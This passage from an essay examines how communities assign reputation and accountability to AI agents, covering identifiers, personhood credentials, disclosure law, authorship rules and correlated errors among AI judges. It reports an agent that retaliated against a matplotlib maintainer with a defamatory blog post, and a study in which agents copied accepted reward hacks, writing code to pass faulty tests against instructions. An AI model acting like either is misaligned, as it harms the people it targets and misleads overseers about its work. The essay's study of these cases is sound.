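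The update left LessWrong's separate rule for agents unchanged. An agent may write text and submit the post, but it must work with a person who puts substantial thought into the post and vouches for it. The main author must be an existing human account. The rule doesn't mention karma, but votes on such a post would presumably count towards that person's score. It is less clear whether an agent listed as a co-author would get a share. Either way, an agent can't ordinarily build up a record by posting on its own.

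The one exception is that an agent may post without a human partner if it has information that isn't widely known and has carefully concluded that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects. It may do so even if somebody wants the information kept secret. The exception is more likely to apply to an agent at or beyond the frontier of AI capabilities whose existence isn't public. It is in effect a whistleblower rule for cases where requiring a human sponsor would defeat the purpose. Readers would have no track record to consult and would have to judge the information itself. An operator could invent a dramatic secret and have an agent post it, so moderators would still need a way to check the story.

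One commenter on the updated policy proposed going much further by letting agents publish under their own names and earn karma in a controlled way. Whenever someone published an essay written with a model's help, an agent running on that model, with its own lasting memory, could state whether it endorsed the essay. Readers could then learn which agents had good judgement. This would give an agent a public history of commitments, which is part of what LessWrong's staff find missing from AI text. But karma comes from readers' votes, so an agent could earn it by being persuasive. Its endorsements would help readers only if someone later checked how often they had been right.

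## Who answers for an agent's record

An agent's reputation score could attach to at least five things: the account, the model, the software around the model, the operator or the developer. The LessWrong commenter wanted it to attach to an agent with a lasting memory, while the site's rule makes a person vouch for whatever an agent writes. With a human contributor, usually only the person behind the account matters. A dispute in February 2026 over a small code change showed how separate the five can be for an agent.

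### An agent attacks a maintainer

Volunteers maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) describes how a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement in response to an issue labeled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the proposal. The account belonged to MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

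Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, explains that matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, to limit the work for maintainers. He had also set this issue aside for a beginner to learn from, and had spent longer writing it up than fixing it would have taken. The maintainers later decided the change was too fragile to use anyway. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to the agent's blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to him, and took the article down.

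Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. They described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog often about its work. When it reported a comment, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not ordered the attack or read it beforehand. When the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally and left it running.

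Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved the post, and a 5 percent chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. These are the victim's own estimates, and the operator's account cannot be verified, but some evidence supports the first possibility. The code proposal, the attack and a later apology came within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the agent researched and wrote its long posts faster than a person could have.

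GitHub could have suspended the account, but the operator could have opened another. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account, because that would have removed the public record of what happened.

The companies that developed the models were in a poor position to act. The operator had switched between models from several providers, so no company could see everything the agent was doing. Any of them could have closed the operator's account, but only after connecting it to the blog post.

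Responsibility for the agent's instructions was just as unclear. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, which both the operator and the agent can edit. Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down". The operator didn't know when that line had appeared, so the agent may have written the instruction that best explains its behaviour.

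The operator could stop the agent and had something to lose, but was anonymous. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but didn't publish them because he didn't want a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent went quiet. As far as anyone knows, the operator faced no consequence except losing the experiment. Shambaugh might have sued for defamation and asked a court to make GitHub or the model companies identify the operator, but few volunteers would go through that over a blog post.

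### Five things a score could attach to

Each candidate copes differently with the changes that agents commonly go through:

| Score attaches to | The model is new | The instructions are new | One operator runs fifty accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Keeps a score that another system earned | Keeps the score | Fifty separate scores |
| Model version | Starts again from zero | Keeps the score, even if behaviour changes | One score, shared with every other user of that model |
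| Model plus software and instructions | Starts again from zero | Starts again from zero | One score if all fifty are identical, but a trivial edit separates them |
| Operator | Keeps the score | Keeps the score | One score, if the community knows who the operator is |
| Developer | Keeps the score | Keeps the score | One score, shared with all the developer's customers |

Most communities score the account because they can see it. Suppose an agent has made 1,000 contributions and 95 percent were right. Its operator then switches to a cheaper model that is right 80 percent of the time. After another 100 contributions, the account's record still shows 93.6 percent. It falls to 90 percent only after the new model has made 500 contributions, 100 of them wrong. Counting only recent work solves much of this delay, as Community Notes does when it cuts a writer's quota after a few rejected notes,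 but it also makes a long good record worth less.

An operator with fifty accounts can also choose which one to show people. Suppose fifty agents each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. The chance that a particular agent gets at least nine right is about 1 percent, but the chance that at least one of the fifty does is about 42 percent. The operator can then retire the others and advertise that one, and a reader who sees only its record has no way to know about the other 49.

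A score for the model would build up quickly, because thousands of agents would contribute to it. It would also penalize careful operators for what careless ones did with the same model, and Rathbun's instructions show how much an operator's care can matter. A developer's score would be broader still. It might help a community decide which companies to deal with, but it would be little help in judging a particular agent.

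What a reputation score should track depends on its purpose. If readers want to know whether the next contribution is likely to be right, the score should reflect the record of the exact combination of model, software and instructions. If the aim is to give someone a reason to behave well, the score should follow the operator, who is still there after every upgrade. Because one score can't do both jobs well, a community could keep two records and give a trusted operator's new version a shorter trial. Wikipedia does something close to this when a known operator proposes a new bot task.

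*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on agents that pay one another, similarly argues that an agent's identity should be more than a name and should bind together the operator, the model or software version, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. The version is difficult to check. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* discusses using a hash, a short code computed from the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Two agents running the same release would have the same hash, so it identifies the system but not the particular agent. And since the leading companies keep their weights secret, an outsider usually can't compute the hash and has to trust someone else's report of it.

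### Why journals refuse AI authors

Scientific journals have the clearest existing rule on who answers for work that an AI helped produce. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct and authorship, ruled out AI authors in a position statement because an AI tool can't take responsibility for the work (COPE, 2023). The tool isn't a legal entity, so it also can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. The human authors are fully responsible for the paper, including any parts an AI produced, and must disclose which tool they used and how.

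The rule has spread widely. The American Mathematical Society has adopted COPE's statement, according to its *Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, gives the same instruction in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, a section it added in January (ICMJE, 2026).

Some venues have loosened their rules on AI text without changing who can be an author. FAccT, a computing conference on fairness and accountability, banned generated text in papers for its 2026 meeting. In *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announced that authors may now use it if they disclose it and take full responsibility. AI systems still can't be authors. English Wikipedia takes nearly the opposite approach, banning generated text even when a person is willing to take responsibility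 for it.

Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, accepts that an AI can't take responsibility but points out that many human authors can't either. On a large medical trial, one person may collect data at a single site while another runs the statistics, and often nobody understands every part well enough to vouch for the whole. ICMJE's criteria require each author to be accountable for all aspects of the work, and Levy thinks a great many credited authors don't meet them, including some members of ICMJE.

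Levy sees three options for journals. They could drop accountability as a criterion for authorship, in which case some AIs already qualify. They could enforce it strictly and demote many human authors to a lesser category. Or they could ask each author to answer only for their own contribution, which would fit current practice best and still exclude AIs.

Levy's argument is convincing about understanding but less so about consequences. He takes COPE to mean that an author must be able to assert the paper's conclusions and stand behind them. A statistician who can't explain the biology fails that test. But if the statistician faked the analysis, a university could dismiss them and other researchers would stop working with them. An AI may explain every step of a paper better than its human co-authors can, but it has no job or career to lose. For reputation, the risk of such penalties matters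 more than the ability to explain the work, because it gives an author a reason to be careful.

### Two papers with AI authors

At Agents4Science, a 2025 conference, AI agents were the main authors and also served as reviewers, with people as co-authors and additional reviewers. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), the organizers did this because it is hard to study what these systems can do when journals and conferences prohibit AI authors and researchers often hide how they use AI. The conference received 315 submissions, reviewed 253 and accepted 48, about 19 percent of those reviewed.

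If crediting an AI carried no penalty, fewer people might hide its role. But COPE already asks researchers to describe that role in the methods section, and a researcher who conceals AI use to look cleverer would have the same motive to leave an AI off the list of authors. The conference also kept human co-authors, so it didn't test what happens when no human signs the paper.

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page mathematics paper signed "Claude, Anthropic". It settles the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator (a type of rule for transforming vectors) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. The paper constructs an operator that doesn't. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) reports that an internal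 research model found the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument, and worked with Claude to improve the writing. The mathematics paper credits an OpenAI result from October whose construction Claude read while working on the proof.

The signature matters little in deciding whether to believe the theorem, because the paper came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic acknowledges in its files that Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the paper says it means, so people have to check that. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the proof independently, ran it through three checkers and traced the definitions to confirm that they describe the original problem.

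Reputation had been a poor guide to this problem. Few people had a better record on it than Per Enflo, who helped settle the corresponding question for Banach spaces, a broader class, in the 1980s. In 2023 he posted a paper claiming that every such operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace, the opposite of what Claude's paper proves. When anyone can fully check a contribution, the contributor's record is mainly useful for deciding what to check first.

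A human signature identifies someone who can answer for a mistake, as an earlier case shows. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen also announced a proof that invariant subspaces always exist. Within days, other mathematicians found a gap. Gallardo and Cowen withdrew the paper and promised to make no further announcements until specialists had reviewed the work. They published a useful part of it three years later. If Claude's paper had contained such a gap, any apology and change of practice would have had to come from Anthropic, which both developed and operated Claude. This case is unusually easy because readers know which company to blame. If an anonymous operator had released the paper, Claude's signature would identify only the brand of model.

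Under the rule the AMS has adopted, its journals couldn't accept the paper with Claude as an author. Anthropic could list Claude because it published the paper on its own GitHub page.

### Making authors show that they understand

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Authors submitting to its 2027 meeting may use AI freely if they disclose any substantial use, but the call for papers requires every listed author to be human and responsible for the submission. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee gives as its reason that AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. Such authors can't answer questions at a conference, and there may be far too many of them for reviewers to handle.

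The authors' names are therefore visible to reviewers, the papers are public, and nobody may be an author on more than five. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the result. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides and editing but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

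This makes each submission take human time again. A model can write fifty papers overnight, but a person still needs time to learn enough to talk about one for 20 minutes. The limit of five works for a similar reason, since extra authors are harder to get than extra papers. Even so, STOC's public list shows 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years and slightly above the range the committee had considered reasonable to expect.

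A recorded talk is also easier to fake than a conversation, because an author could rehearse a script that a model had written and nobody can interrupt with a question. Checking the talks would also take each of the 99 committee members about seven hours, if one member watched each video and the videos averaged 25 minutes. A nervous speaker who understands the proof could do worse than a fluent one who doesn't. A short live interview for papers that raise suspicion would be better evidence, although it would be harder to organize.

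Knowledge communities could use the idea that a person can earn credit for an AI's work by showing that they understand it. This is more demanding than LessWrong's rule, which only requires people to vouch for the text. Requiring a video with every Wikipedia edit would be absurd, but a moderator could reasonably ask an operator to explain three edits chosen at random. The operator of a careless agent might struggle to do so.

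### Identifiers for agents

The most direct technical proposal is to give each agent an identifier. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues (2024) suggested identifiers that connect an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer (the party that runs it). *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), also led by Alan Chan, proposes attaching them to single instances of a system, such as one chat session. The deployer would add the identifier to whatever the agent sends, and a website could use it to look up the information that goes with it. If the agent caused trouble, the site would report the identifier and the deployer could stop that instance.

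*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent identifiers to the numbers an operating system gives running programs so that it can shut one down without affecting the others. An identifier could have given Shambaugh someone to contact on the first day. It would also have saved the Wikimedia Foundation a good deal of work, because the foundation had to search its own records before it could attribute edits to OpenAI.

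But an operator who wants to avoid responsibility can leave the identifier off. A service that deals only with agents can refuse any agent without one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that this is harder for services that also have other users, including every community where people contribute. On Wikipedia, an agent with no identifier looks like a human editor. The scheme therefore helps with honest operators and large companies, but does much less about an operator like that of HermeneuticMind, the suspected agent on Wikipedia that disclosed nothing. Attackers could also steal an identifier and do damage in someone else's name.

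A single chat session is the right unit for stopping an agent that has gone wrong, but it ends too soon for the agent to build a reputation. A community would have to link sessions through the operator or the account, which again raises the question of what the score attaches to.

### Delegated authority

South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe how a person can give an agent authority that websites can check. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons that let people log in to one site with an account from another. OAuth lets someone give an app limited access to an account without sharing the password. In the version for agents, the person logs in with a service that confirms their identity, then authorizes the agent to do certain things. The agent receives a digital token that records the authorization.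 When the agent acts, the website checks who authorized it and whether the authorization covers the action.

Agents often pass work to other agents, so a related proposal, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), sets rules for these handoffs. No agent may pass on permissions it doesn't have, and a website must check every handoff in the chain. For example, if an editor lets agent A post comments and edit articles, A could let agent B post comments but not edit. B could then let agent C post comments, but couldn't let it edit. The editor could cancel the permission at any time.

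Existing systems don't support this well. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to give consent and that only one step separates that person's app from the website. Developers who use it unchanged for agents tend to let the agent act as though it were the user, or give it a permanent key with very broad powers. Both make it harder to tell afterwards who did what. As of April 2026, no production-ready standard let every website along a chain of agents trace the authority back to a person.

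Even if the technology worked perfectly, it would show only that an agent had permission. Rathbun's operator had told it to blog often and to answer comments itself, so it had permission, and a token would have allowed the attack. But the token would have proved that a particular account had granted those powers, which would make "I did not instruct it" a weaker excuse. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), which proposes rules for companies, recommends that each AI identity have a designated human owner who is accountable in substance as well as in form. An owner who answers every question with "you respond" meets the formal requirement but does little to meet the substantive one.

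### Proof that there is a person

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, approach the problem by verifying humans. A personhood credential lets someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later study of how to design them, describes three parties: the user, the issuer and the service provider. The issuer checks that the applicant is a person who doesn't already have a credential, perhaps by examining a government document or scanning an iris. The user then proves to the service provider that they hold a valid credential, using a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof that discloses nothing else.

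If the system also gives each person one fixed pseudonym per website, it serves the same purpose as Friedman and Resnick's "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. Such an identifier is much more attractive now that one person can run fifty convincing accounts.

A credential shows that a person obtained it, but the holder can let an agent use the account or rent the credential to somebody else. If people would rent theirs for $50, an operator could get 50 of them for $2,500, which is a serious cost to a hobbyist but a trivial one to a political campaign. Credentials also give issuers a lot of power, since anyone they refuse is shut out of every site that requires one. Many people would also object to an iris scan as a condition of making small corrections on Wikipedia.

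The credential may be more useful for limiting how many agents each person can run than for keeping agents out. Communities could ask each operator for a credential and allow a fixed number of agents per person. Metaculus's limit of one prize bot per user would then be much harder to evade, and operators could stay anonymous but would each have only one reputation to lose. Rathbun's operator could have kept their name private under such a system, but a GitHub ban would have applied to whatever agent they built next.

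### Reputation that travels

A registry would let an agent take its record from one site to another, so an honest agent could join a new site without starting from nothing. On ERC-8004, the blockchain standard that attracted so many fake reviewers, an agent's entry can hold both its ratings and evidence that it did what it promised. Anyone considering the agent can then read that record without relying on the site where the agent earned it.

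Xiong and colleagues trace the registry's problems to its design. The registry stores identities and feedback but leaves outside systems to determine what a rating means, what evidence supports it, how to combine ratings and how to exclude fake reviewers. Those systems mostly don't exist yet. One client might give an agent a 90 for answering quickly and another might give it a 90 for answering correctly, so the average of the two means very little.

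Better defences against fake reviewers wouldn't entirely fix this, because skill at one task is often poor evidence of skill at another. A forecasting bot with an excellent record on Metaculus might still invent a citation on Wikipedia. Portability also makes fraud more rewarding, since a false record would be useful in every community that accepts it. A registry would be safer if it listed specific facts, such as 300 resolved forecasts or two bans for undisclosed editing, and each community decided how much they mattered. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* makes the related argument that blockchain records are useful for making particular claims auditable but can't make trust unnecessary.

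ERC-8004 was running on several blockchains in 2026, but many of its registrations were placeholders with no active agent behind them. Personhood credentials also exist. The best known, World ID, launched in 2023 and uses iris scans. Frameworks for identifiers and delegation are less mature. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged that they were at an early stage and that it was too soon to know whether they would work at scale. For now, communities mostly rely on simpler checks, such as the Stack Overflow login that connects an agent to its owner and the phone number that X requires from AI writers.

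### What the law requires

The law mainly requires disclosure. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act applies to "providers", roughly the developers in this discussion, and "deployers", roughly the operators. Providers must design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated text, images and sound so that software can detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose the text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

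The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for all these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market until 2 February 2027 to begin marking their output.

The exception for reviewed text follows the same logic as the journals' rule, because it drops the label when a person answers for the text. But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity, which probably covers many of the hobbyists who send agents to edit encyclopedias or fix open-source code. The developer's duty remains, but it is unclear how it applies when an operator combines several companies' models with a free program and rewrites the instructions.

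California's bot disclosure law, Senate Bill 1001, has been in force since July 2019. It applies to whoever uses a bot and puts no duty on platforms. As enacted, it prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message, but only where the aim is to sell something or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law could cover an agent that hid its nature while promoting a product in Stack Overflow answers, but it would not normally cover an undisclosed agent that argues about philosophy on a forum or writes Wikipedia articles about forecasting.

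Neither law would have helped Shambaugh much. He rejected the code because the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent, so he already had the information that disclosure laws provide. But he didn't know the name of a person who would answer for the agent, and neither law required the agent to display one.

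## One ranking for humans and agents, or two

Even when a community knows that an account belongs to an agent and who runs it, it still has to decide how the agent should rank beside people. The communities covered so far have decided this in very different ways:

| Community | May an agent hold an account? | Does it earn a score? | Same scale as people? | What the score buys | Who judges | Who answers for it |
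|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Yes, for approved tasks, but not to write articles | No | – | – | The approvals group, then any editor | The operator |
| Stack Overflow | Not to post generated answers | Only until moderators delete the answers | Yes, while hidden | Editing and moderating powers | Voters and moderators | The account holder |
| Stack Overflow for Agents | Yes, if a person claims it | Yes | No | Readers' trust | Agents and people who try the solution | The owner |
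| Community Notes | Yes, as a writer | Yes, a hit rate | Same raters, separate limits | More notes a day and more posts to choose from | Human raters | The operator, whose name may not be public |
| Metaculus | Yes | Yes, a peer score | In some contests | Rank, and prizes in bot tournaments | The outcome, as staff record it | The bot's maker |
| r/changemyview | Not to post AI comments | Only by hiding | Yes, while hidden | A visible count of deltas | Mainly the person who posted the opinion | Nobody, unless someone traces the account |
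| LessWrong | Normally only alongside a human author | Not ordinarily | – | – | Readers | The human author |

### Who does the checking

Much of the difference comes from how much work it takes to check one more contribution, and who does it. Metaculus staff settle each question once, and software then scores every forecast on it, so adding a 174th bot to a tournament takes hardly any extra work. The site can let almost any bot in and wait for the results. On Wikipedia, every extra article takes volunteers' time to check, even if it turns out to be sound. Community Notes falls in between, because X rations raters' time by allowing AI writers with poor records fewer notes.

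AI-generated reports of security flaws overwhelm the volunteers who maintain open-source software, but an AI tool called XBOW reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, where companies pay people to find flaws in their systems. XBOW had reported 285 flaws, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW, credited its success to confirming each suspected flaw with conventional software instead of relying on a language model.

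Suppose an agent suspects 100 flaws, ten of them real, and a person needs half an hour to assess each report. If the agent reports all 100, people spend 50 hours, or five hours per real flaw. If it tests them first and reports only 12, including all ten real ones, people spend six hours, or 36 minutes per real flaw.

### Judge the contribution and ignore its author

Willison reports that when matplotlib's maintainers refused code from the agent MJ Rathbun, it told them to "Judge the code, not the coder". TomWikiAssist and the human opponents of German Wikipedia's ban made much the same argument.

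A rule about content is easier to enforce than a rule about authorship because anyone can examine the content. English Wikipedia's guideline partly reflects this, since it instructs reviewers to look beyond style. If nobody admits to using AI, a ban on AI text therefore works much like a rule about quality.

But knowing who wrote a contribution can make it easier to judge. TomWikiAssist accepted this in its blog post *Being Flagged* (2026). It wrote that its typical mistakes were wrong years and badly filled-in citation templates, not invented sources, and that disclosure "lets reviewers make better decisions". If it was right about its own mistakes, a reviewer who knew what it was could have checked the dates first.

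Having contributors supply the proof themselves, as XBOW does and as Anthropic did when it published a computer-checked version of Claude's theorem, works well when a proof is easy to verify. It can't work for votes and ratings, because the only thing to check in a "helpful" rating is the rater's judgement. A community that ignored who was rating couldn't tell that fifty favourable ratings came from one operator.

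### Let agents earn scores on a separate track

HackerOne now lists individual researchers separately from what it calls AI-powered collectives. CyberScoop reports that the change followed complaints about comparing a company's tool with individual people. In HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*, co-founder Michiel Prins says that bots do well on flaws with predictable patterns, while individuals still find most of the high-impact ones. HackerOne has an interest in saying this because its business depends on human researchers, but the two groups do seem to do different work.

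A shared ranking can hide differences in what people and agents work on. On Community Notes, for example, much of AI writers' apparent lead over people arose because the two groups worked on different posts.

Separate rankings may also protect people's motivation. Top places are a reward a community can give for free, but there are few of them. If a contest with 500 forecasters gives gold medals to the top 1 percent, five operators running much the same bot could win all five. Most entrants would never have won one, but the people who might have can be important contributors. Indicator reports that in 2024 the top 1 percent of Community Notes authors wrote almost a third of all helpful notes.

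However, there is little evidence that machines at the top drive such people away. Of the people who wrote their first Community Note in early 2023, 63 percent were still writing six months later, compared with 44 percent of those who started in late 2024. Nearly all of that decline came before X admitted any AI writers. Some people may also enjoy trying to beat a machine. A site could test the effect by hiding AI accounts from the ranking for a random half of its members, then comparing how long each half kept contributing.

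The main practical difficulty with separate rankings is deciding who belongs in which. XBOW has a team of people behind it, and many human researchers use AI. HackerOne's division between individuals and collectives makes some sense because it also reflects how much labour and money each entrant has. But someone who leaves nearly everything to an AI could presumably still be listed as an individual.

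Separate tracks could also hide that agents have become better than people. Metaculus avoids this by giving bots and Pro Forecasters the same questions, even though only the bots compete for the tournament's prizes. Community Notes instead separates roles, letting agents write notes but not rate them.

### Give agents no standing

English Wikipedia takes this position on article writing, partly because agents can produce so much text. In Reporters' Lab (2026), Hannah Clover, Wikimedian of the Year in 2024, praised the rule as simple and clear. That simplicity saves editors time because they can remove openly AI-written text without first proving it wrong.

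But a ban can give operators a reason to hide their agents. Suppose an account that contributes freely is worth 10 to its operator, and the community catches 60 percent of hidden agents before they achieve anything. Under a ban, disclosing is worth 0 and hiding is worth 4 on average. Even if the community caught 90 percent, hiding would still be worth 1. But if disclosed agents had a restricted role worth 5, disclosing would be worth more than hiding at the 60 percent rate.

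Penalties can also make staying away better than hiding. If the operator loses 10 when caught, hiding under a ban is worth 4 − 6, or −2. But such a penalty only works if the community can identify the operator and the operator has something to lose.

After TomWikiAssist was blocked, Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, acknowledged the problem. "We got pretty lucky with this one operating in the open," Lebleu said, according to Gadget Review. Even TomWikiAssist added its disclosure only after a patroller had flagged it.

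Supporters of a ban can answer that some operators will hide their agents even when agents are allowed. Community Notes has an official channel for agents, yet at least one account has mass-produced notes outside it. A supervised role would be useless to an operator who wants to slip advertising into articles. Still, a restricted role should lead some well-meaning operators to disclose their agents, which would leave moderators fewer hidden accounts to look for. Wikipedia's approval process could provide such a role, for instance by letting agents suggest sources on talk pages.

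### When a score gives power over people

A leaderboard rank gives an agent no authority over anyone, but an account with enough points on Stack Overflow can vote to close other people's questions and delete their answers. Earning those points by answering questions well is little evidence that an agent can judge other people's work fairly. The same is true of a person, but a person has limited time to use that power.

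ClueBot NG can revert people's edits because it was approved for that one task at a known error rate. This seems a safer basis for granting power than a points total, because the bot is tested on the work it will do.

In TheWrap's *X Says AI Will Create, But Never Rate, Community Notes*, X's Keith Coleman defended the ban on AI raters by saying that AI models "make mistakes, they hallucinate things, they can be biased". People make mistakes and have biases too, but his argument is much stronger if AI models tend to make the same mistakes as one another.

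### Why eight agents may count as one and a half

Groups are often more accurate than individuals because their members' errors partly cancel out. Suppose n raters each estimate how good a note is. Their errors average zero and have variance s², a measure of how large the errors typically are. If the errors are unrelated, the average of all the estimates has an error variance of s²/n. If every pair of raters has errors that correlate at r, the variance is larger:

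s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

To find how many independent raters would do equally well, set this equal to s²/m and solve for m:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Eight bots whose errors correlate at 0.6 count as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.6), or about 1.5 independent bots. Adding more bots barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, which is about 1.7 here. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same limit for panels of AI judges.

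| Correlation of errors | 8 voices count as | 1,000 voices count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The formula is exact for averages when every pair is equally correlated, and only a rough guide for majority votes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Panels of ten people counted as 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three similar tests. That comparison favors people, though, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100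 human annotators as the correct answer, so a mistake shared by most people would have counted as correct.

Other tests give similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check labels for online shopping and found that they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still beat each individual judge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got an answer wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent.

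The highest correlation comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 Metaculus questions that already had answers. Their errors correlated at 0.77, so the three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But some of the models' correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human range also comes from a different study, so the true gap between models and people could be smaller.

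Using models from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In Kohli's test, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly under another way of reading the models' judgements.

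Their formula shows why accuracy can matter more than variety. If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims, they would both accept the same 4 percent even if their errors were independent. That overlap rises to 8.2 percent with a correlation of 0.26 and 9.8 percent with a correlation of 0.36. Replacing one model with one that accepts only 10 percent of false claims would lower the overlap to 6.3 percent, even at the higher correlation.

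The average correlation can also understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent, about twice as many as their pairwise correlations predicted. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure. Using better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models.

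The best reply comes from *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), by Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at Mantic. They tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used four of the models. Grok 4 ranked only third by itself, but leaving it out lowered the combined score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because they made similar forecasts. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on, which exaggerates its advantage. Even so, the result suggests that a leaderboard of individual scores is a poor guide to which bot a crowd should add next.

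None of this is a reason to reject a single well-sourced note or article by an agent. Correlated errors matter when a community combines many judgments, as it does with votes, ratings and median forecasts. People would have the same problem if they all consulted the same few models. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched and found no clear sign that the models had shifted people's forecasts towards their own, but the test was too weak to rule this out.

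### Agents that copy accepted cheats

Agents can also become more correlated when they read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could report the fault, submit correct code anyway, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code just to pass the test.

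Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7 percent cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could see what their teammates had submitted and whether it had passed. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

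Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw one still cheated. A note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 percent. Warnings from honest agents were more effective if they came before a cheat was marked as accepted. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82 percent copied an accepted one.

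This is a problem for any community that displays its most successful work, because agents may learn from that work what the community will tolerate. Moderators who find that a highly rated post involved cheating should probably hide it from agents as well as correct its score. But Vaid tested only programming tasks and planted the first cheat in most experiments. The habit also largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes.

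### What the rules could look like

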